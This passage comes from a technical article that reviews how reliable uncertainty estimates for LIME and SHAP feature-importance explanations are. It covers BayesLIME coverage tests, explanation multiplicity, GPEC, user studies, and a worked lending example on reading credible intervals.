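| Only some subsets sampled | Included | Included if each run draws new subsets |
| Finite number of fill-ins | Included if each perturbed input gets fresh fill-ins | Included if each run draws new fill-ins |
| Wrong conditional distribution | Missing | Missing |

The second row depends on whether the program reuses the same background rows for every subset. Suppose it draws 100 rows once and reuses them, and the black box returns its first feature, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature's average in the background will typically be off by 0.1, and so will the marginal importance of feature 1. For an input where the feature is 1, about 95 per cent of backgrounds give an importance between 0.8 and 1.2.

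For any one background, a linear surrogate fits the averaged outputs perfectly, so BayesSHAP's interval becomes extremely narrow as the number of queries grows. If the program instead takes a new background row for each perturbed input, the variation in the filled-in values becomes part of the surrogate's errors and widens the interval, as it should.

A wrong conditional distribution is harder to detect. If the correlation between the feature and its copy is 0.9 but the generator assumes 0.5, the copy's conditional Shapley value is estimated as 0.25 instead of 0.45. Repeated runs all give values near 0.25, so BayesSHAP's interval narrows around that wrong value.

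### How much repeated runs disagree

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use "explanation multiplicity" for cases where reruns of the same explainer give substantially different explanations. Their study, which first appeared in January, held the trained model and the input fixed. They ran KernelSHAP five times per input, each time with 100 new random background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. With a neural network for tabular data called FT-Transformer, the leading feature changed as follows:

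| Dataset | Features | Test cases | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Cases where the five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Hwang and colleagues caution that they could not fully separate the effects of background sampling from those of subset sampling. On Give Me Some Credit, however, their budget of 1,024 subsets covers every subset of the ten features, so the disagreement there should come from the background rows. The top three features differed in 49 per cent of pairs with 100 background rows, and still differed in 19 per cent with 1,600.

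Comparing rankings is a strict test because a small error can reorder features whose importances are small and close together, as many are on Give Me Some Credit. The numerical distance between two runs almost never exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues derived from random explanations. The disagreement between rankings still matters when a lender reports only a ranked list of reasons.

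A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk, but no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

Replacing the random rows with 100 cluster centres greatly reduced the disagreement between runs, but it also changed the value they were estimating, because the cluster centres form a different background distribution. On Give Me Some Credit, 78 to 90 per cent of the resulting explanations, depending on the model, differed in their top three features from an explanation based on the full training data. For a decision tree the figure was 89 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for random rows.

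Hwang and colleagues reran conditional estimates on the diabetes data. For an FT-Transformer, the leading feature differed in 5.2 per cent of pairs of runs with conditional estimates and 7.1 per cent with marginal ones. For a simpler network, the rates were 5.8 and 9.0 per cent. Conditioning may not explain the lower rates, because the conditional estimates used 1,000 fill-ins and the marginal ones used 100 background rows. All the conditional runs relied on the same 313 training rows, so any error from that small sample would have affected every run.

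### Retraining the black box

Retraining the black box also changes the explanations. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining usually changed the explanation more than a new background did on two small datasets, and less on two large ones.

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, published in May, build a feature ranking from this kind of variation. They draw bootstrap samples of the data, train a model on each, and compute SHAP values for the rows that the sample left out. For each feature, they add up the absolute values over those rows. The score is

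$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where $P_0$ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, $m$ is the median of the non-zero totals, and $s$ is the standard deviation across runs. Since $m^2/s$ is $m$ times $m/s$, the score rewards features that are both large and steady. It does not let a reader tell the two apart. An always-active feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20, and so does one with a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.25.

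In a simulation with 600 rows and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried signal, RoSHAP ranked eight of those ten in its top 12, whether it used 10 runs or 1,000. A single SHAP run ranked five in its top 12 according to the table of results (four according to the text), and it gave the feature with the strongest signal an importance of 0.00.

Retraining suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter across models trained on similar data. In a leukaemia dataset with 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements, three models with perfect test scores had different top-three genes, and laboratory tests of the wrong genes would be expensive. Retraining is less useful to a bank customer who wants to know why a particular model turned her down. Someone who can only query a black box cannot retrain it. Retraining also does not reveal errors in the rule for missing features, because every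 run applies the same rule.

### Intervals for importance over a population

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, published in September, derives confidence intervals for conditional values. They concern a feature's importance over a whole population and not its role in one prediction. The importance of feature $j$ is

$$\Psi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} w_S\,\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - v(S))^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - v(S \cup \{j\}))^2\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

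where $w_S$ are the usual Shapley weights and $v$ is the conditional average. $\Psi_j$ measures how much knowing the feature reduces the squared gap between the black box's output and the best guess from the known features. Averaging over the population makes the interval tractable, because an interval for one input would have to rely on the few rows near it.

Gnasso's program splits the data into three parts. For each part, it uses the other two to fit a model of how the features depend on one another. It then goes through 30 random feature orders and draws 20 fill-ins for the missing features for each subset that comes up. Squaring a gap based on a noisy average would give a result that is too large on average, so the program splits the fill-ins into two groups of ten, calculates the gap from each group and multiplies the two gaps. This removes the bias because the two groups' errors are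 independent. The program calculates the final interval from the scatter across rows.

Gnasso tested the intervals on simulated data with known importances, using the black box $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ in the tests with normally distributed features. The table gives the coverage, which is the share of 95 per cent intervals that contain the target value, for 500 rows:

| Relation between features 1 and 2 | Coverage, feature 1 | Coverage, feature 2 |
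|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Correlation 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Correlation 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Dependence of a type the fitted model cannot represent | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Coverage was worse with more data. At a correlation of 0.9, coverage for feature 1 fell from 0.76 with 500 rows (in a separate set of simulations) to 0.46 with 2,000. The estimated standard error fell by about half, from 0.29 to 0.15, but the actual scatter of the estimates fell only from 0.51 to 0.46. Gnasso attributes this to the features being nearly collinear, which makes the conditional distribution hard to estimate well enough.

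The sampled feature orders offer a simpler explanation. At a correlation of 0.9, feature 1 contributes 8.41 if it comes before feature 2 in the order and 0.76 if it comes after. If the program uses the same 30 orders for all the rows in one part of the data, as the paper's notation suggests, there are only 90 orders in total. Sampling so few orders would by itself make the estimate scatter by about 0.40, however many rows there are. Combining this with the reported standard errors gives a predicted total scatter of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 rows, compared with the 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46 that Gnasso observed.

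If this is right, using more orders would fix the intervals. Gnasso varied the number of orders, but only with independent features, where the order doesn't affect a feature's contribution.

The last row of the table is also hard to interpret. The features in that test were about as strongly related as normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.87, and when features are that strongly related, the intervals have poor coverage even with the right model. We therefore can't tell from this test how much of the shortfall in coverage comes from the wrong conditional distribution.

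Another of Gnasso's simulations closely resembles the copied feature. The black box returns $2x_1 + x_3$, and feature 2, which it ignores, has a correlation of 0.8 with feature 1. Gnasso built the intervals in the same way for both methods:

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| True importance of feature 1 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| True importance of feature 2 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Share of intervals for feature 2 that exclude zero | 100% | 5% |

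A feature can have significant conditional importance only because it is correlated with other features, so significance is not evidence that the black box uses it. When Gnasso applied the method to data on concrete strength and California house prices, all eight features in each dataset were significant. Some of them may be significant only because of these correlations.

Gnasso, too, recommends a joint importance for features with correlations of about 0.9 or more. A joint importance would also remove the disagreement between the two methods in the simulation with the ignored feature. Features 1 and 2 are independent of the rest, and their joint importance is 4.00 whether the fill-ins are marginal or conditional.

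## What the intervals cover and what they leave out

Gnasso could check intervals against importances known from a simulation. But nobody knows the exact target value for a real black box, so Slack and colleagues tested the BayesLIME and BayesSHAP intervals against much longer runs of the same methods. Their test covers one source of error, the random draw of perturbed inputs. Several other sources can change an explanation just as much.

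### Coverage

Slack and colleagues computed 95 per cent intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how many contained the importance that the same method gave with 10,000. Across thirteen datasets and image classes, BayesLIME's coverage ranged from 91.4 to 97.2 per cent and BayesSHAP's from 87.9 to 98.4:

| Data | Black box | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS and German Credit | Random forests with 100 trees | 95.5–96.9% | 87.9–89.6% |
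| MNIST, digits 1 to 7 | Two-layer convolutional network | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |
| ImageNet, four classes | VGG16, an image network | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |

BayesLIME's average coverage is almost exactly 95 per cent. BayesSHAP's intervals missed the reference more than twice as often as they should on both tabular datasets. A plausible reason for these misses is that BayesSHAP's response model treats the Shapley weights as indicating the size of the surrogate's errors, although they were not designed for that. (The paper's text gives BayesSHAP's minimum coverage as 89.2 per cent, but its table gives 87.9 per cent for COMPAS.)

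The long run uses the same black box, input, proximity weights and linear surrogate as the short one, so the test concerns only sampling error. The long run has some sampling error too, but its intervals are only about a tenth as wide. An error that small would make a true coverage of 95.0 per cent appear as 94.9.

Coverage is also an average over many features and inputs. Each image had twenty regions, so even if coverage were exactly 95 per cent, an average of one interval per image would miss its target value. If the misses were independent, all twenty intervals would contain their target values in only 36 per cent of images. The published figures do not show whether misses are more common among the regions with large importances, the ones people look at.

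These black boxes are small or old by current standards, and the results may not carry over to large language models. A long text has far more words than the 100 perturbations used here, so the prior would strongly influence the importances. A language model that samples its output can also give different answers to the same prompt, which adds real noise to the surrogate's errors.

Most of the coverage tests used a nearly uninformative prior on the error variance. Slack and colleagues also tried 25 settings of that prior for BayesLIME on the digit 4, and coverage ranged from 72.2 to 100 per cent. Coverage was lowest with a prior equivalent to 100 earlier perturbations with almost no error. This prior has the same weight as the 100 real perturbations, so it halves the estimated variance and makes the intervals about 29 per cent narrower.

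Full coverage can also be a bad result. At the other extreme, the prior was worth 100 earlier perturbations with an average squared error of 100, although the black box returns probabilities between 0 and 1. By BayesLIME's formulas, each interval is then wider than ± 2.5, so it always contains the reference but gives the user no information. A report of coverage should therefore include the typical interval width. With weak priors, worth a tenth of a perturbation or less, coverage stayed between 95.7 and 96.9 per cent unless the assumed error was implausibly large. The experiment did not vary the prior on the importances themselves, and that prior causes the trouble with correlated features.

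Focused sampling improved stability by an average of 53 per cent in a test of 40 inputs. LIME and KernelSHAP used ordinary sampling in that test, so the gain probably comes from the choice of perturbed inputs, and it is not evidence for the intervals.

Sampling error also inflates the stability measure, which divides the change in an explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest ratio among nearby inputs. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and have identical target values, but their estimated explanations differ by 0.02 through chance, the ratio is 0.2 instead of 0. A method can therefore look more stable only because its estimates are less noisy.

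### The size of the neighbourhood

In one test, Slack and colleagues compared explanations with known coefficients instead of with the results of a longer run. Their black box takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and applies a different linear rule in each quadrant. They treated the coefficients for the input's quadrant as the truth, and explanations with narrower intervals tended to be closer to those coefficients.

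However, the relation fails near a border when there are many queries. For positive $y$, the slope along $x$ is 0.3 to the right of the vertical axis and −0.8 to the left. Suppose we explain a point just to the right, with $y$ so large that no perturbation makes it negative. Half of the perturbed inputs land on the left, so the target value is the average slope, −0.25. With 1,000 equally weighted inputs and a standard deviation of 1, BayesLIME's formulas give −0.25 ± 0.02, which has the opposite sign to the slope at the point itself. A much smaller neighbourhood that stays on the right would give 0.3.

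In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) found the same effect in trained models. They used a decision tree to divide inputs with eight features into six groups. In each group, a different set of three features was supposed to determine the label. They trained a random forest on these data, ran LIME 100 times on one input from each group and recorded the top three features each time.

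LIME mostly picked the three features that the tree used to form the groups, and in several groups it missed the features that mattered locally. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the perturbations to a tenth for one of these inputs, LIME found the three local features. The smaller spread also helped with a gradient-boosted model (another combination of decision trees), but one of the grouping features remained prominent.

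Neither answer is simply wrong, because a forest that has learned the groups does respond to the grouping features over a wide neighbourhood. However, the paper's labelling rule, as written, adds three numbers between 0 and 1 and checks whether the sum is at least zero. That would give every input the same label, so the experiment must have used a slightly different rule.

Zhang and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random draw of perturbed inputs, the choice of settings such as sample size and neighbourhood, and differences between inputs in how credible the explanations make the model look. BayesLIME's interval covers the random draw and widens when the sample is small, but it does not cover the choice of neighbourhood.

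I would not call the third item uncertainty in the explanation. The evidence for it comes from a text classifier that separates posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92 per cent accuracy. For one post, LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run, which Zhang and colleagues consider relevant. For another, it picked uninformative words. If the classifier relies on uninformative words, an accurate explanation should list them. The first list is also less reassuring than it seems, because Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider.

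In their last example, Zhang and colleagues treat agreement between runs of LIME as evidence about COMPAS, a program they had no access to. They trained a random forest to imitate its risk scores, and LIME consistently ranked race and age among the top five features for two defendants. They call these explanations trustworthy and conclude that COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features. But the forest could use race as a stand-in for information that COMPAS has and the forest lacks, and repeating LIME on the forest cannot rule that out.

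### Nearby decision boundaries

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its predicted class changes. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* connects the shape of this boundary with how much LIME's rankings vary between runs. The study explained 1,000 inputs from each of two datasets, one of diabetes patients and one synthetic. In both, the inputs fell into two clusters, one of which, the "stable instances", had almost no variation in ranking. About 69 per cent of the diabetes inputs and 28 per cent of the synthetic inputs met the study's cut-offs for stability, although the cut-off for the synthetic data was ten times as lenient.

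They suspected that explanations vary when several parts of the boundary are about equally close, because each run then samples a different mix of them. To test this, they predicted that an input would be stable if the second-nearest boundary point was at least 5 per cent farther away than the nearest. They report that 89.2 per cent of the inputs predicted to be stable were stable, and that the rule identified 95.1 per cent of all stable inputs. Averaging the results in their table gives about 92 and 91 per cent instead, but the rule works well on these data by either set of figures.

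Near-zero uncertainty here means only that the ranking does not change. This happens when the gaps between the importances are large compared with the sampling error, whether or not the surrogate fits. The study also found almost no correlation between a feature's importance and its scatter (0.13 and 0.01 on the two datasets). BayesLIME's formulas predict this when the perturbations are independent coin tosses, because every feature then gets an interval of about the same width.

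The researchers wanted less scatter in the importance estimates for the important features, so they changed LIME to perturb those features over a wider range. On the diabetes data, the standard deviation of the top feature's importance fell from 0.011 to 0.0092, but the average standard deviation for the top two rose from 0.0117 to 0.013. The change also alters the input generator and therefore the target value, so estimates that scatter less may center on a different value.

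More complex black boxes had less stable explanations. The study measured complexity by counting the boundary points that were at most 5 per cent farther away than the nearest one. On the diabetes data, the count averaged 3.7 for logistic regression and 29.8 for a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Across five models, the correlation between this count and the instability of the explanations was 0.84, but with so few models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The count also depends on the search program, because even a flat boundary like that of logistic regression has infinitely many points only slightly farther away than the nearest one.

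GPEC, the method introduced in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, computes an uncertainty score from the shape of the decision boundary. The paper motivates it with an example of two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and get the same diagnosis. If the boundary near them is jagged, their explanations can differ in which features matter most, so a doctor who has seen one explanation knows little about the other.

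GPEC first explains a set of inputs with any ordinary method. It then fits a Gaussian process to the explanations, treating each importance as a function of the input. The uncertainty for a new input $x^*$ is

$$V(x^*) = k(x^*,x^*) - k_*^{\top}\,(K + D)^{-1}\,k_*$$

Here $k$ is a measure of similarity between inputs, $k_*$ lists the similarities between $x^*$ and the inputs already explained, $K$ holds the similarities among those inputs, and $D$ holds the sampling variances of their explanations. These variances can come from BayesSHAP. The formula starts with the uncertainty before any explanation and subtracts the amount by which the neighbours' explanations reduce it.

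At its default settings, GPEC calculates the similarity between two inputs by averaging $e^{-d}$ over many pairs of points on the decision boundary, where $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the boundary between the two points. It gives more weight to points closer to the inputs. In the simplified case where both inputs lie on the boundary and all the weight falls on the inputs themselves, their similarity is $e^{-d}$. If they are 0.2 apart and the boundary between them is straight, the similarity is 0.82, and one noiseless explanation reduces the other's uncertainty from 1 to 0.33. If the boundary winds so much that the path is 0.6 long, the similarity is 0.55 and the uncertainty falls only to 0.70.

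To test the method, the researchers trained increasingly regularised black boxes, which tend to have simpler boundaries. A boundary-aware score should then fall. The table gives the drop in average uncertainty from the least to the most regularised model, calculated from their results:

| Dataset | GPEC | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 26% | 2% | 0% |
| Online shoppers | 56% | 5% | 0% |
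| German Credit | 91% | 47% | 5% |
| MNIST, weight penalty | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST, weight penalty | 83% | 74% | 77% |

GPEC responded much more strongly on the tabular data but not on the images. On a third image dataset, CIFAR-10, its score hardly changed. BayesLIME's intervals can react to a winding boundary, because a linear surrogate fits badly if the boundary bends within the neighbourhood. A strong weight penalty may also flatten a network's output, which would shrink both the importances and their intervals.

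GPEC and BayesLIME measure different kinds of uncertainty. An explainer with no randomness has no sampling error, but GPEC can still report high uncertainty for its explanation of an input, because the explanations of nearby inputs would be a poor guide to it. This warning is useful to a doctor who wants to generalise from one patient to the next, but it does not mean that the explanation of the first patient is inaccurate.

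### Noisy inputs and other versions of the model

The intervals described so far leave out error in the input itself, such as an inaccurate sensor reading or an applicant's misreported income. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) carry this error through to the explanation. They draw many plausible true values for the uncertain measurements, compute the feature contributions for each version of the input and plot their spread. If a wine's alcohol reading may be off by one percentage point and the surrogate adds two quality points per percentage point, alcohol's contribution is uncertain by two points, however many perturbations are drawn around the recorded value.

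The black box is one of many that the same training procedure could have produced. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez trained five image networks of the same design from different random starting weights. They ran LIME 100 times on one photograph in two ways. In the first, each run used new perturbed images and the average output of the five networks. In the second, every run used the same perturbed images, but each query went to a randomly chosen network.

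The importances varied over roughly similar ranges in both experiments. The most and least important regions were the same each time, but the order of the others was often unclear. So fixing the perturbed images would still leave uncertainty from the disagreement between networks.

The second experiment probably understates this uncertainty because it picks a new network for each query, which lets the networks' differences average out within a single explanation. For example, a feature coded as −1 or 1 might have a coefficient whose standard deviation across networks is 0.1. The fitted coefficient then has a standard deviation of 0.1 if one network answers all 1,000 queries, but only about 0.003 if a random network answers each query. A customer deals with one particular network, so the larger figure is a better guide to how her explanation might change after retraining. Hwang and his co-authors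 measured that effect directly by explaining each retrained model separately.

Schulz and colleagues summarise their results by ranking the features in each surrogate and measuring how well the rankings agree. Using more perturbations per surrogate raised the agreement. Using more surrogates did not raise it but made its measurement more precise. Dividing the photograph into three regions instead of eight also raised the agreement, but made the explanation coarser.

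CXPlain, which Schwab and Karlen published in 2019, trains a separate model to produce explanations. It estimates uncertainty by training several copies of that model on resampled data (bootstrapping) and comparing the importance scores they produce. The copies can agree because they are accurate or because they all smooth over the same details. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* reports that disagreement between rankings on its synthetic data, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no agreement), was 0.07 for CXPlain and 0.57 for LIME. CXPlain was therefore more consistent in this test, but not necessarily closer to the truth.

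In the same tests, BayesLIME's scatter on the diabetes data was 0.031, about twice LIME's 0.014. The two methods use nearly the same estimator, so the difference probably comes from settings such as the number of perturbations.

A low uncertainty score means something different for each method:

| Method | What varies | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME, BayesSHAP | The perturbed inputs | A new sample would give similar importances |
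| Aggregated surrogates | The perturbed inputs, the network that answers, or both | The surrogates rank the features alike |
| CXPlain | The data used to train the explanation model | Retrained explanation models agree |
| GPEC | The explanations of other inputs | Similar inputs are a good guide to this one |
| Wang and colleagues' method | The measured values of the input | Measurement error hardly affects the explanation |

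The prediction can be unreliable even if all of these scores are low. For example, a black box's output may be almost linear near an input even if it had no training data there. LIME then fits well and the intervals are narrow. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose withholding an explanation if the model is uncertain because it lacks data. If the uncertainty comes from overlapping classes, they show a counterfactual, a similar input with a different label. They show feature importances only for inputs with little uncertainty of either kind.

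Whether to withhold an explanation of a guess depends on the reader. A tidy explanation may mislead an applicant, but an auditor may want to know what the program does when it guesses. Estimating a lack of training data also usually requires access to the model or to several trained versions of it, which someone who can only send queries does not have.

### How people use uncertain explanations

Wang and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they see the uncertainty of each feature's contribution. Participants accepted or rejected wines with the help of a program that estimated quality from five chemical measurements. The researchers analysed data from 131 online workers. Each worker used two of five displays and judged 15 wines with each. One display showed the contributions as ordinary bars, and another added the uncertainty of each bar. Two others shrank the contributions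 of uncertain measurements and shifted the credit to the other measurements, and one of these two also showed the uncertainty that remained.

Showing the uncertainty increased the time people took per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds. It did not significantly change their trust, confidence or the quality of their decisions. They got 12.0 of 15 decisions right with the uncertainty shown, compared with 12.6 with the ordinary bars. With the shrunken contributions and no uncertainty shown, they got about 13.9 right and trusted the program more.

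Wang and colleagues deliberately chose wines on which the program performed well, so anything that made people follow it more closely was likely to improve their results. A main reason to show uncertainty is to help people notice when the program is wrong, which the study did not test. Its results are therefore not enough to conclude that designers should hide uncertainty.

Interviews with 12 other participants suggest how people misread the display. One became less sure of the total score after seeing the uncertainty of its parts, although these only broke down the total uncertainty of ± 1.9 that he had already seen. Another thought vinegar taint should have raised a wine's score. The program gave it −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0, and she used that uncertainty to keep her own view, adding 1 to her estimate of the score.

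Even experts can misread the word "uncertainty". *FINCH* (2025) tested a tool for visualising how features interact on users who were all experienced in machine learning. The uncertainty display confused them at first, and one took it for the uncertainty of the prediction, but they understood it in the end. A label such as "range expected from a new sample of perturbed inputs" would be clumsier but harder to misunderstand.

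Studies of uncertainty in predictions give mixed results. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants who saw visual explanations placed more trust in the model that was more certain. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a program's classifications of blood cells. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, despite seeing uncertainty scores. But the uncertainty score was low in half of those 30 cases, so the experts may have trusted the score too much rather than ignored it.

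In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers checked facts with an AI system's help. Some saw a written explanation of its uncertainty, some an explanation of its verdict and some only a numerical uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly found the source documents most useful, whichever version they saw. For feature importances, the nearest equivalent to source documents might be letting users change an input and see the black box's new output.

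*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations that give intervals instead of single values. Participants relied on the AI more with these explanations than with no explanation, but only if they could see all the important features. These intervals describe changes to the input, not errors in a feature's importance. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the evidence that explanations in general help users is mixed.

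Neither these studies nor the test with masked digits examined credible intervals like BayesLIME's. Slack and colleagues left the effect on users' trust to future work, so it is still unclear whether such intervals improve decisions.

### Reading one explanation

A made-up example shows how to read an explanation with intervals. A lender's model gives an applicant a 0.78 probability of default. BayesLIME explains this output with twelve features, 400 perturbations and an average proximity weight of 0.5. A coin toss decides whether each feature keeps the applicant's value or takes that of a random past applicant. Four of the importances are:

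| Feature | Importance | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Loan amount | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| Time in current job | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Postcode | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.06 |

The other eight importances are close to zero. The intervals imply a typical surrogate error of about 0.20 and an R squared of about 0.3.

The intervals support the claim that the first three features raise the output on average over inputs like those sampled. To cover all twelve features at once, the lender would need to widen each interval from ± 0.04 to about ± 0.06, and the intervals for the first three would still be above zero.

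Missed payments also very probably matter more than the loan amount, even though their intervals overlap. The right way to compare them is to use the interval for the difference between their importances. Under independent coin tosses the two errors are nearly uncorrelated, so the difference is 0.07 ± 0.057, and the posterior probability that missed payments have the larger importance is about 99 per cent. For loan amount and time in the job, the difference is 0.03 ± 0.057, and the probability that loan amount has the larger importance is only about 85 per cent. Distinguishing these two would take about 1,400 queries in total if the gap stayed at 0.03.

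The low R squared limits what these averages say about the applicant herself. Postcode might raise the output for large loans and lower it for small ones, which would leave an average near zero. Several other tempting conclusions also need evidence that the intervals do not contain:

| Conclusion | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The model ignores postcode. | Queries that change only the postcode, for many combinations of the other features |
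| With fewer missed payments, she would have got the loan. | The model's output for exactly that application, and the lender's cut-off |
| The ranking does not depend on the explainer's settings. | Explanations with other neighbourhood sizes and input generators |
| A similar applicant would get the same reasons. | Explanations of similar applications |
| Next year's version of the model will give the same reasons. | Explanations of several retrained models |
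| She really has a 78 per cent risk of default. | Repayment records of past applicants with similar scores |

An accurate caption for the first row would be "When we replaced other details at random, her own payment record raised the model's estimate by 0.17 to 0.25 on average, compared with a random applicant's record." The lender can defend every part of this caption, though it is longer than "main reason: missed payments".
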